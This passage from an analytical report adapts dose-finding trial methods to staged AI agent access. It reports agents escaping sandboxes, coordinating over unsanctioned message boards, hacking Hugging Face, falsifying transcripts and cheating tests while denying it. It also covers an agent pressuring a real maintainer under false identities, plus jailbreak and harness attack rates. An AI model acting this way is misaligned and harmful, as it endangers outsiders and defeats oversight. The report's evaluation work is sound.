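| STELLA | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| DrugAgent | +70 | +46 | +18 | 0 |

GPT-5.2 gave harmful help on 2% of the requests by itself and on 72% inside DrugAgent. Across all 20 combinations, the rate rose in ten, stayed the same in six and fell in four. The falls in this table are too small to mean much, because two percentage points is a single request out of 50. In a sample this size, a rate of 20% has a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 34%. Some falls outside this table were larger. Under one rewording of the requests, CACTUS lowered the rate for all four models, by 6 to 14 points.

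The biggest changes came with an adaptive attack, in which a program revises each request based on the model's earlier answers. Under this attack, the rate rose in 19 of the 20 combinations. GPT-5.5's rate rose from 2% when the model ran on its own to between 38% and 60% inside the harnesses.

A working model would underestimate that jump. Suppose the bare model is level 1 and the agent is level 2, with skeleton values of 1% and 2% as in the earlier example. The power curve that fits a 2% rate at level 1 predicts 3.6% at level 2, less than a tenth of what Lee and colleagues observed. A rule against skipping levels wouldn't prevent the overshoot, because it occurs when moving up just one level.

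The experiment doesn't show that tools caused the change, because a harness also brings new instructions, extra context and repeated calls to the model. Lee and colleagues don't know which of these matter. They measured harmful answers, a level 1 harm, and used GPT-5.5 for all three judges, even when judging its own answers. They also counted a request as harmful if any of its three answers was harmful, so their scores can be higher than the rate per answer. If 10 of 50 requests have at least one harmful answer, the score is 20%, but between 10 and 30 of the 150 answers were harmful, a rate of 7% to 20%. An access team could improve on this design by staying within one harness and adding one tool at a time.

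### Measuring harm at the top of the ladder

At level 5, a harm event could injure an outsider, so evaluators can't just run the agent a few hundred times and count the harm events. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes another method. Language models simulated the whole environment, including the internet, and no action had any effect outside it. AISI asked the tested model only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. It had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block such activity, to see what the model would attempt without them.

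Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack (one that reaches its victims through software they rely on) against a project outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5, which is older still, never did in a smaller set of tests. Rates this high don't take many runs to tell apart. With 100 independent runs per model, 29 attacks would give a 95% interval of about 20% to 39%, and six would give about 2% to 13%.

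So evaluators can measure a harm rate of several percent even for actions they would never permit in reality. It is less clear whether the simulated rate matches the real one. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), AISI thinks the main limitation is that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and acted differently. This could bias the rate in either direction, since a model might attack more freely if it concluded that nobody could be hurt, or hold back if it suspected a test. AISI thinks Astra might attempt the same thing outside a simulation, partly because of earlier incidents such as its own 122 runs with live internet access.

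The rate also depended on the prompt's wording. AISI took the ten scenarios most likely to trigger the behaviour and told the model more plainly that anything not listed was out of scope. Full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs (52%) to 4 of 49 (8%). If AISI chose the ten scenarios using the same runs that produced the 26 attacks, some of the fall is due to chance, because scenarios picked for a high count tend to produce fewer attacks when rerun. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a sixfold drop. The model's permissions did not change, so the result supports treating the prompt as part of the access level, as Anthropic's Siren test did.

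Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The owners of an access trial would have to decide in advance whether an attack after an ambiguous reply counts as a harm event. Their decision could also change the comparison between models, since GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked for permission.

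An agent's harm rate also depends on what counts as harm. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports an earlier AISI study of cheating in cybersecurity tests, which AISI defined as taking an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action to achieve the goal. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 12.6% of runs, twice its rate of completed attacks in the September simulation. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview attempted it in 7.8%. The models often did not admit to cheating when questioned afterwards, so evaluators need to count cases from logs rather than rely on the agent's own account.

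### A new model at the same access level

The September test compared models under similar conditions, and the newest one had more than four times the attack rate of its predecessor. The difference between models was even larger in a second AISI test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The models had to gain administrative control of its research systems. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, excluding one run that an infrastructure fault cut short. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

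Twelve successes out of twelve give 95% confidence that the true success rate on this one network is above 78%. But the conditions favoured the attacker. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models had their safeguards disabled, no security staff responded to the intrusion, and the goal was narrow. A configuration error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended.

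This was a capability test because AISI assigned the attack as the task. It still matters to an access trial because the lower access levels depend on barriers the model can't cross. If a team approved GPT-5.6 Sol for level 3 partly because it couldn't break out of a well-defended network, the same permissions might amount to level 5 for GPT-6 Astra.

The security company Irregular also found a large gain on its benchmark, FrontierCyber, whose challenges may require a model to discover a new vulnerability or exploit a known one. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on easy, medium and hard challenges, but most medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any in the top difficulty class.

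But a newer model can still do better on some measures. OpenAI reports that Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as unauthorised transactions, in realistic browsing and computer work. OpenAI's system card for Astra, a safety report on the model, also describes a simulation using more than 54,000 internal tasks for its coding agent, Codex. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports fewer serious flags for Astra.

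| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope attacks in AISI's simulation | 6.3% of runs | 29.2% of runs |
| Zero Energy network compromised | Never | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Serious flags in OpenAI's simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |

An access level cleared for one model is therefore not cleared for its successor, even when the developer has good evidence that the successor behaves better overall. Owners also cannot assume they know whether the harm rate will rise or fall and adjust for it.

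Pooled results can hide a recent change, so the owners should start a new count for each model. With a 10% target, the BOIN boundaries would lower access after three or more harm events in the first 20 runs. A model with Astra's harm rate of 29.2% would reach that threshold 96% of the time, and one with Sol's rate of 6.3% would reach it 13% of the time. Running a new model 20 times at each access level already cleared is a small precaution before switching to it.

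### Harm after a series of harmless steps

An agent's harm rate can also change within a session, as its files and conversation build up. *Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built around this possibility, with 157 chains of requests. Each chain starts with a simulated employee asking for ordinary edits to office files such as procedures, access tables or training logs, which persist from one request to the next. In most chains, a later request would make one of the files unsafe, for example by weakening an approval rule. A chain counts as a failure only if a file ends up in an unsafe state that the researchers specified in advance, whatever the model says.

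Across nine models, 44.4% of 1,403 judged results were failures. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest failure rate (20.5%) and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite the highest (92.9%). If each model contributed about 156 results, the 95% intervals for these two rates are roughly 15% to 28% and 88% to 96%, so the difference is far larger than the sampling error. The overall rate is a poor estimate of any particular agent's failure rate, and it would change with a different choice of nine models.

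The agents could only list, read and write files in a sealed sandbox. They couldn't run code or reach a network, which puts them below level 2 on the ladder. A low level doesn't guarantee a low harm rate when someone is steering the agent towards harm. In scenarios about loss of control, the average failure rate was 93.3%, and no model's rate was below 70%.

The overall rate doesn't prove that gradual pressure works, because a model might have made the same unsafe edit if the employee had asked for it straight away. To test whether the gradual pressure matters, researchers need to compare the same risky request early and late in a chain. The benchmark allows this by placing the request at controlled positions.

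The chains also show a weakness in promotion rules. A chain can have up to 20 turns, so ten or more clean edits may come before the risky request. A rule that removes the reviewer after ten clean approvals could do so just before the reviewer is needed. The early edits also give the agent no real opportunity to do harm, so they shouldn't count as evidence.

Bisconti and colleagues also tried some of the models in other harnesses. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a failure rate of 24.4% inside Claude Code, close to its original rate. GPT-5.3's rate fell to 3.8% in a version of the Codex harness, but the agent also did less of the harmless work. The researchers distinguish an agent that avoids harm from one that fails to operate its tools.

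An access trial could easily confuse an agent's ability to act with its tendency to do harm. Suppose an agent manages to act in only 10% of its runs, and 4% of all its runs end in harm. It then does harm in 40% of the runs in which it acts. If the next access level gives it a working tool that lets it act in every run, its harm rate could rise from 4% to 40% without any change in its tendencies. Evaluators should therefore report how often the agent completes harmless tasks at each level, along with its harm rate.

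### What the testers are told

Rewriting the red team's instructions might change a trial's harm rate even when the model, tools and prompt stay fixed. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, first reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods and found that their instructions varied along thirteen dimensions. The instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than five hundred words, and some never stated what would count as harm.

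They then ran an experiment with one AI attacker. They took five real sets of instructions, from organisations including Anthropic, Meta and AISI, and rewrote each one for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, giving 45 versions. The attacker produced 100 attacks from each version and tried them on five models, making 22,500 attacks. The attack method, its settings and the judge stayed the same.

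Instructions that named the harm very broadly or very precisely led to more successful attacks than those in between. Attacks also succeeded more often with short or long instructions than with medium-length ones. Instructions that included examples had higher success rates, while those that explicitly defined harm had lower ones. The same patterns appeared when a frontier model was both attacker and target.

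The result about definitions is awkward for an access trial, which needs a precise definition of a harm event before it starts. One solution would be to give the full definition to the people who score the runs and a looser description to the testers. The evidence about definitions is weaker than one might expect from 22,500 attacks, because Feffer and colleagues deliberately varied only the kind of harm and the level of detail. Length, examples and definitions came with the five original texts, so other differences between the texts could explain part of the effect attributed to definitions. The attacker was also an AI, and human testers may respond differently.

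The owners should finalize the testers' instructions before the first cohort and publish them with the results. If they add examples to the instructions between level 2 and level 3, a higher harm rate at level 3 may come from the examples rather than the new access.

### Attack rates and harm in ordinary use

All the harm rates above come from situations that researchers chose because harm was likely. Most work that people give an agent is nothing like this. To see how the two are related, let $q$ be the share of real tasks that resemble the test scenarios. The harm rate in use is then

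$$R_{\text{use}} = (1-q)\,R_{\text{ordinary}} + q\,R_{\text{test}}.$$

OpenAI's coding simulation had 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks, which gives a rough rate for ordinary work of 0.06%, or one task in 1,600. AISI's rate of 29.2% is more than 450 times as high. The two studies counted different events, but most of the difference probably comes from the tasks.

The formula also shows that Astra could be safer than its predecessor in some deployments and more dangerous in others. If GPT-5.6 Sol's 73 flags came from the same number of tasks, and a flag is as bad as a simulated attack, Astra has the lower overall harm rate when fewer than about one task in 320 resembles AISI's scenarios, and the higher rate above that share. A company that uses the agent for routine programming might stay well below this threshold, while one that uses it for security testing might not.

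Owners should set separate targets for ordinary work and for work under attack, because neither rate can replace the other. Applying the attack rate to all use would greatly overstate the expected harm and might stop a useful agent from being released. But owners can't rely on a small $q$ if hostile users can reach the agent, because an attacker chooses the tasks and can repeat the ones that work. Owners should therefore report $q$ as an assumption that needs checking after release.

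### Forecasting harm too rare to appear in the trial

Simulating past tasks, as OpenAI did, can also forecast harm across a deployment. If a million new tasks resembled the 54,218 in the simulation, Astra would produce about 630 serious flags, with a range of about 430 to 880 after allowing for sampling error.

This scaling doesn't work for harm that never appeared. With no events in 54,218 tasks, the rule of three shows only that the rate is probably below one in 18,000, which could still mean about 55 events in a million tasks.

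Evaluators could apply extreme-value statistics, which engineers use to estimate floods higher than any on record, to estimate risks greater than any seen in testing. They would estimate the probability of harm for each task, including tasks where no harm occurred, and study how quickly tasks become rarer as that probability rises. Suppose that out of 1,000 test tasks, ten have a harm probability above 0.01% and only one has a probability above 0.1%, so tasks ten times as dangerous are ten times as rare. If that pattern continues, the worst of 100,000 tasks in real use would cause harm about 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for the worst task in the test.

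The forecast is sensitive to how quickly danger falls off across tasks. If 100 test tasks had shown harm probabilities above 0.01%, with still only one above 0.1%, the falloff would be faster, and the worst of 100,000 tasks would cause harm about 1% of the time. Evaluators therefore need good estimates for the moderately dangerous tasks, which require many runs. A task with a harm probability of 0.01% causes harm once in 10,000 runs on average. For a brief text answer, a developer can reduce the number of runs by reading the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible word, but a long agent run has no easy equivalent.

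Both methods also assume that future tasks will come from the same mix as the test. AISI based its September scenarios on earlier incidents and found this a valuable way to test a new model. It cautions that a full assessment would also have to detect failures that no earlier model has shown, which it calls an urgent and open technical question.

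## Case reports: trials in which many units failed together

Forecasts based on past runs are most misleading when a new kind of failure affects many runs at once. Trials of both drugs and AI agents have gone wrong this way. Published accounts are a poor guide to how often such failures occur, but they show how a failure spreads and how long the people in charge take to notice it.

### Two drug trials

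On 13 March 2006, six healthy men in London received TGN1412, an experimental antibody for leukaemia and autoimmune disease. According to the review *TGN1412*, all six developed severe reactions soon after the first infusion. They must all have received the drug before anyone could see one man react and withhold it from the others. *Living in LALA land* describes a life-threatening immune reaction that left some of the men with permanent injuries.

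Six reactions in six men are strong evidence about that dose. If the men's reactions were independent of one another at that dose, we can be 95% confident that the dose would harm more than 61% of similar people. But the trial is only one observation of how often a new antibody is this dangerous.

Monkeys given the drug had released low levels of cytokines, the immune signals behind the men's reactions, and the review argues that this should have prompted more caution. The investigators had also based the starting dose on a predicted harmless dose, and the prediction was badly wrong for humans. An access team makes a similar assumption when it starts a new model at an access level that an older model passed.

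Ten years later, harm took longer to appear in a trial in Rennes, France. Mallet, Dubray and Dualé (2016), in *FAAH inhibitors in the limelight, but regrettably*, report that single doses of up to 100 mg of the drug BIA 10-2474 had caused no serious adverse events. The next phase gave volunteers five or six daily doses, and six of the volunteers on the highest dose had serious adverse events. One died and five others went to hospital, according to *Elevated Brain Fatty Acid Amide Hydrolase Induces Depressive-Like Phenotypes in Rodent Models*.

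The harmless single doses had not revealed what repeated dosing would do. The owners could make the same mistake in an access trial if they cleared a level using one-hour runs and then let agents work at that level for days. The length of a run is part of the exposure, so they should increase it in steps too.

#### Dosing one person first

After the London trial, recommendations from an expert group chaired by Sir Gordon Duff considerably changed how investigators run first-in-human studies. Under the European Medicines Agency's rule of *sentinel dosing*, staff dose one person in each cohort before the rest. With *staggered dosing*, they also wait between dosing each of the remaining people.

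These precautions help most when a drug harms nearly everyone. The table shows the expected number of people harmed in a cohort of six if staff stop at the first reaction and every reaction appears before the next dose is due:

| Chance that the dose harms each person | All six at once | One first, then five together | One at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 3 | 1.75 | 0.98 |
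| 20% | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.74 |

Dosing one man first as a sentinel would have spared the other five in London if the doctors had waited long enough before continuing. When the risk of a reaction is 20%, the sentinel usually has none and the other five get the drug anyway, so the precaution makes little difference.

The wait between volunteers has to suit how the harm develops. In a trial like the one in Rennes, a sentinel who took one dose and was observed for a day would probably have seemed fine. Starting the volunteers a day apart could still have helped. When the first had taken five doses, the second would have taken four, and doctors could have withheld the second volunteer's fifth dose. This works only if the harm depends on accumulated doses and staff stop everyone's treatment as soon as one person falls ill.

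### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can exploit flaws in software. Each agent was meant to work alone and without open internet access, but some broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI allowed three outside researchers, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

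According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected.

#### Why this is nearer to one event than to 700

Dividing 700 by 1,200 gives a harm rate of 58%, with a 95% interval of about 56% to 61% if the agents were independent, but this result means very little.

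The denominator includes only agents that had already found the message board. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents in total, for example, 3.5% of them joined the attack. The numerator is just as arbitrary, because the incident can count as one harm event, as 700 if each agent that joined is counted, or as more than 17,000 if each action is counted. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach adds up the daily totals in Hugging Face's account and gets 17,613 separate actions.

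The agents' decisions were also closely connected. One agent set up the main board on the evening of 8 July, and more than 50 others joined within a few hours. About ten hours after the board appeared, another agent arrived and went on to coordinate much of the work. Wijk and colleagues estimate that this agent sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 runs, nine had received work that could be traced to it.

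Many of the agents also shared a motive. Those that looked for ways to cheat had usually received tasks that were unintentionally impossible. Greenblatt (2026) reports that they found a cheat for the whole test within four hours. They wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they got their answers, so they spent days trying to deceive it. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort, and its main aim seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked.

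Even a modest correlation between agents would remove most of the information in the count. Under the design-effect formula, 1,200 agents are equivalent to about ten independent ones if the intra-cluster correlation is 0.1, and to two if it is 0.5. If evaluators count the whole deployment as one unit that failed, the 95% interval for the failure rate runs from 2.5% to 100%.

The incident also gives little idea of how large the next one would be. Agents in the same deployment had set up a different message board about five hours before the main one, on the same day, but it attracted far less use. A repeat of the test might involve a dozen agents or several thousand.

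#### Earlier failures were connected too

OpenAI had seen signs of trouble before July. Agents first left messages for one another on 12 May, through a shared service that supplied software packages. By 26 May, they had used that service to reach the internet. In late June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the service.

Estimating a rate from these three or four failures as if they were independent would be misleading, because each episode made the next one easier. OpenAI trained the model mainly responsible for the July attack while agents were already using an earlier message board. On 19 July, agents from a different model used material that earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access.

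OpenAI had also repaired the service on 5 and 6 July, then resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again on 8 July. A step-by-step trial would have treated the repaired service as new and started again with a single run. OpenAI did launch its agents in batches, with more starting on 10 and 11 July, but the gaps between batches gave no protection because nobody used them to check what the earlier agents were doing.

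Another problem would affect any trial that counts harm from transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, an agent had falsified part of the record, in each case on a small scale. The transcripts were also so long and numerous that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. An access trial needs logs that the tested model can't alter, such as network records kept on a separate machine.

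### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute compared two simulated company networks using seven models. Ten of the 122 runs (8.2%) included unsanctioned action against outsiders. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval would be about 4% to 15%.

That average conceals large differences between models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate | 95% interval if independent |
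|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1% to 15% |
| The other five together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

The 8.2% therefore depends on how many runs AISI gave each model. At each model's observed rate, about 26 of the 122 runs would have included unsanctioned action if all had used Mythos 5, and between three and four if all had used Sol.

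Applying the overall rate to other models requires allowing for this clustering. Assuming that the other five models had equal numbers of runs, the clustered standard error described earlier is about 4.9 percentage points, twice the ordinary one. The usual interval would then run from below zero to 18%. A rate can't be negative, so the lower limit is a sign that seven models are too few for this method.

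The Mythos 5 runs also show clustering. AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by Sol, but most came from one long effort by a single agent. The reused accounts also linked some runs. However, iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that four Mythos 5 runs independently exposed attack tools to the internet. Counting only those four gives a rate of 9%, with an interval of about 3% to 22%. This rate is probably too low, because it leaves out any other run that acted independently.

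The comparison between models also needs care. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) points out that AISI had not shown that it tested the two models under matching conditions. In some runs, for example, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could solve the task only by going outside its scope. If one model received that prompt more often, the prompt would account for part of the difference.

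The definition of harm matters even more. In the worst case, an agent spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code into a real open-source project, using false identities to pressure the maintainer. A bystander warned that the code was malicious, and the maintainer refused it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the 19 actions. A trial that counted only actual damage would therefore have recorded no harm events in 122 runs, instead of the ten it would have recorded by counting attempts, and might have raised access. AISI says the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow, which is a good reason to count attempts.

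#### Why the model acted this way

AISI's original report identified a difficult task, persistent pursuit of the goal and open internet access as contributing factors. It did not settle how far the agent understood that its targets were real. According to Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control*, the agent had ruled out one form of attack because it would cause real-world harm, but later concluded that its actions had real consequences and continued anyway. A refusal early in a run is therefore weak evidence about what the agent will do several hours later.

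On 23 October 2026, AISI published a follow-up that tested possible explanations. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that researchers gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of what it had done so far, then either let it continue or asked whether going ahead would be harmful. In some versions, they told it that the target was a real person with no connection to the test.

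This information did not reduce the attack rate. The model often agreed that an attack would be harmful and then carried it out. When it misjudged whether its targets were real, it always mistook real people for simulated ones. Simple confusion would probably have caused some errors in the other direction too. AISI calls this *motivated reasoning*, meaning reasoning biased towards a conclusion that lets the model continue its task.

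The result seems to conflict with AISI's experiment on GPT-6 Astra, in which stating the task's scope more clearly sharply reduced attacks. However, the experiments used different models and different kinds of warning. GPT-6 Astra received a rule at the start of the task, while Mythos 5 received a fact about its target partway through an attack. An access team should test both kinds of warning before relying on either.

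In its own analysis, Anthropic restarted the agent from one point in the original transcript. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The original attack was therefore not a rare accident for Mythos 5 in that situation.

The 83% is not a harm rate per run, however, because most runs never reach that point. The two are related by

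$$P(\text{attack}) = P(\text{reaching that point}) \times P(\text{attack from there}).$$

If one in 43 runs reaches it, the overall rate is about 2%. The replays measure the last term well, but there is only one case for estimating the other. Evaluators can still turn a single incident into an experiment by replaying it many times in a sealed environment.

### One misconfiguration at two companies

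In late July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The count later rose to four incidents. Anthropic reports that one partner built all four evaluations involved. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

Obsolete identifies the partner as Irregular, the company behind the FrontierCyber benchmark. OpenAI then disclosed that Irregular had made the same mistake with some of OpenAI's models, which also broke into a real target.

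These cases at two companies both trace back to one contractor, so they are not independent evidence that network barriers often fail. They are better evidence about the models, because agents from both developers attacked real systems after the same kind of mistake gave them the opportunity.

The error also changes the meaning of the 0.002% rate calculated earlier from three cases in 141,000 runs. Most of those runs may have had no route to the internet, so the model had no chance to harm an outsider in them. If the fault affected one run in a thousand, there would be three cases in 141 exposed runs, a rate of about 2%. The 0.002% figure would then mostly measure how rarely the barrier failed, and would not predict what the same model would do with open access at level 5.

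Anthropic later searched its transcripts again. A scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents and nothing else as severe. This is reassuring, but finding four out of four gives 95% confidence only that the search catches more than 47% of such cases. The known incidents may also be the easiest to find, and a Claude model may share some blind spots with the Claude models it is checking.

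### What a case report can establish

A single case can show that a failure is possible. Before July 2026, AISI had not seen an agent try to deceive real people in this way without specific prompting. Now that it has, evaluators can no longer leave such behaviour out of a protocol as only theoretical. A detailed account can also show how a failure spread, as the record of assignments on OpenAI's message board did.

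A collection of cases can't supply a harm rate, because nobody publishes incident reports about tests in which nothing happened. The number of reports also depends on how hard people look. OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July 2026, and Anthropic followed about a week later with its first cases, which it had found by reviewing old runs. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that two testing organisations announced further cases on the same day in August. Several disclosures in two weeks therefore don't mean that the harm rate had suddenly risen.

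It can also be hard to tell how widely a case applies. After the Rennes trial, work on the whole class of drugs stalled. *What we have learned about the endocannabinoid system in developmental psychopathology* reports that later investigations traced the injuries to effects specific to BIA 10-2474. Trials of related drugs slowly resumed, but many of the paused trials were never completed. The pause was reasonable while nobody knew the cause, but it set back drugs that did not have the same problem.

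An access team faces the same choice after an incident. If the cause might lie in a shared network or monitor, it makes sense to stop every model that uses it. The team can then replay the incident with other models to check whether the cause is narrower. When Anthropic did this, the other models rarely began the same attack, which indicated a narrower cause.

The team can base simulation scenarios on case reports. In one scenario, an agent could open a message channel and half the cohort could join an attack. The team would then check how much harm occurs before the design stops the trial. A design that performs badly needs a smaller cohort or better isolation, even if the scenario's probability is unknown.

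### How long discovery took

The size of a shared failure depends heavily on how long it continues before someone understands it. The table uses dates from OpenAI and AISI:

| Event | Began | First warning to the owners | Owners understood it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents leave messages for one another | 12 May | About 26 May | After 6 July | More than 55 days |
| OpenAI agents take control of the package service | 26 June | 27 June | 5 July | 9 days |
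| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face's production systems | 11 July | 19 July | 20 July | 9 days |
| AISI agents act against outsiders | 25 July | 28 July | 28 July | 3 days |

The delay in the first row is counted until senior incident staff understood the message board's significance. They had not yet understood it by 6 July. Anthropic's original cases don't fit the table because no alarm led to their discovery, so the delay depended on when someone decided to look.

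On 27 June, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious network activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the package service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. Eight days later, the service had failed and investigators found that agents controlled it.

Hugging Face noticed the July attack before OpenAI did. It cut off the intruders' access on 13 July and announced the breach on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI first found evidence of its own agents' involvement on 20 July.

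Damage can continue even after a prompt alarm. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems. At 14:43, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. Responders began stopping the test at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of its alert, but by then its agents had been acting against outsiders for up to three days.

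For an access trial, the delay that matters runs from the harmful action to the moment when staff stop the runs. If a team starts $r$ runs a day and this delay is $d$ days, about $r \times d$ more runs will start before anyone can intervene. To keep within a budget of $b$ harm events even if every run fails, the team needs

$$r \le \frac{b}{d}.$$

With a budget of ten harm events, a nine-day delay allows about one run a day and a three-day delay allows about three. If staff could always find harm and stop the trial within an hour, they could start 240 runs a day. The formula assumes one harm event per run and doesn't count runs already in progress, so the real limits are lower.

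Time-to-event weighting doesn't remove this limit, because it adjusts the estimated harm rate but can't stop runs that have already started. A team can measure how long its staff take to stop a trial by planting a harmless imitation of an incident in a run without telling those on duty.

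## Observation of practice: staged releases, permission ladders and restarts

AI developers already raise access in steps. They release a model to a few organisations before the public, restart their tests under tighter conditions after an incident, and give agents wider permissions at work after they perform well. A dose-finding protocol for any of these would name the levels, define a harm event, set a target rate, fix the number of runs behind each decision and specify when to reduce access. Published accounts usually describe the levels but rarely include the target rate or the number of runs. Developers may have unpublished internal limits.

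### Staged releases

In 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages over about nine months, starting with the smallest version. The staged releases of 2026 have instead varied who can use a model and which of its safeguards are on.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but kept it from the public, fearing that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. According to The Indian Express's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing. AISI released its findings six days after the announcement. Anthropic restricted the model because of what it could do, so a low harm rate among the first users would not have removed the reason for the restriction.

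The US government responded by arranging voluntary evaluations of new models at its testing centre, CAISI. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the standards the centre would use remained unclear. A developer could therefore submit a model without knowing what result would be acceptable.

GPT-6 Astra's release had more visible stages, both for the number of users and for the safeguards. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model went first to customers in Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, and would then go to a select group of customers before becoming broadly available. Стандарт's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара* adds that paying subscribers would get it within days. The general version refuses advanced cyber requests, such as writing a working exploit, and OpenAI plans to relax these limits gradually for specialists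 whose identity it has verified.

A stage of a few days can catch only harm that becomes apparent quickly. OpenAI had taken nine days to understand that its agents had entered Hugging Face's systems. If similar harm had begun on Astra's first day with Daybreak customers, OpenAI might have opened the model to subscribers before anyone noticed.

The choice of early users also limits what a developer can learn from them. Suppose one in 1,000 members of the public tries to use a model for crime, but none of the vetted specialists do. If the specialists get access first and cause no harm, that provides no evidence about crime once the public has access. The first stage can still reveal accidents, because an agent can delete the wrong files for a trustworthy user too. Drug trials have a milder version of this problem when they recruit healthier patients than doctors will later treat.

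The closest figure to a harm rate in the launch material comes from a test that OpenAI modelled on the Hugging Face incident. The test measures whether a model goes beyond its authorised scope when it faces a hard or impossible task. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. OpenAI tested Sol without its production safeguards, so the comparison is fair only if it tested Astra without them too.

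AISI's simulation later that month found that a pre-release version of Astra made unsanctioned attacks in 29.2% of runs. Small samples are unlikely to explain the gap with OpenAI's result. If Astra's true rate in OpenAI's test had been 29.2%, even nine independent runs would have had less than a 5% chance of showing no violations. The difference more likely comes from the tasks, the safeguards or the model version. An owner with a 5% target would have passed Astra on one test and failed it on the other, so a target harm rate means little unless the owner also specifies the test.

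OpenAI released the next version differently, offering GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol to paying subscribers and through its programming interface at launch in November. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that both reached the "Critical" level for cyber risk, as the first Astra had. The new Astra was also OpenAI's first public system rated "High" for its ability to speed up the development of other AI. In response, OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests.

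This is like starting a dose-finding trial of a new drug at the dose an older one had reached. That can be reasonable if the two are similar and the safeguards have improved, and OpenAI had two more months of experience with Astra. But the September release was staged and the November one was much broader, even though both had the same Critical rating, so the rating alone can't have determined the number of stages. Without a published condition for skipping the smaller groups, outsiders can't tell whether evidence about harm or commercial pressure led to the broader release.

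### Restarts after the summer incidents

Anthropic, AISI and OpenAI each paused some work after the incidents of July to September, then restarted with less access or closer supervision. Their published conditions mostly concern the test environment rather than the model's harm rate.

This approach has a clear logic. The chance that a run harms an outsider is

$$P(\text{outsider harmed}) = P(\text{model tries}) \times P(\text{barriers fail when it tries}).$$

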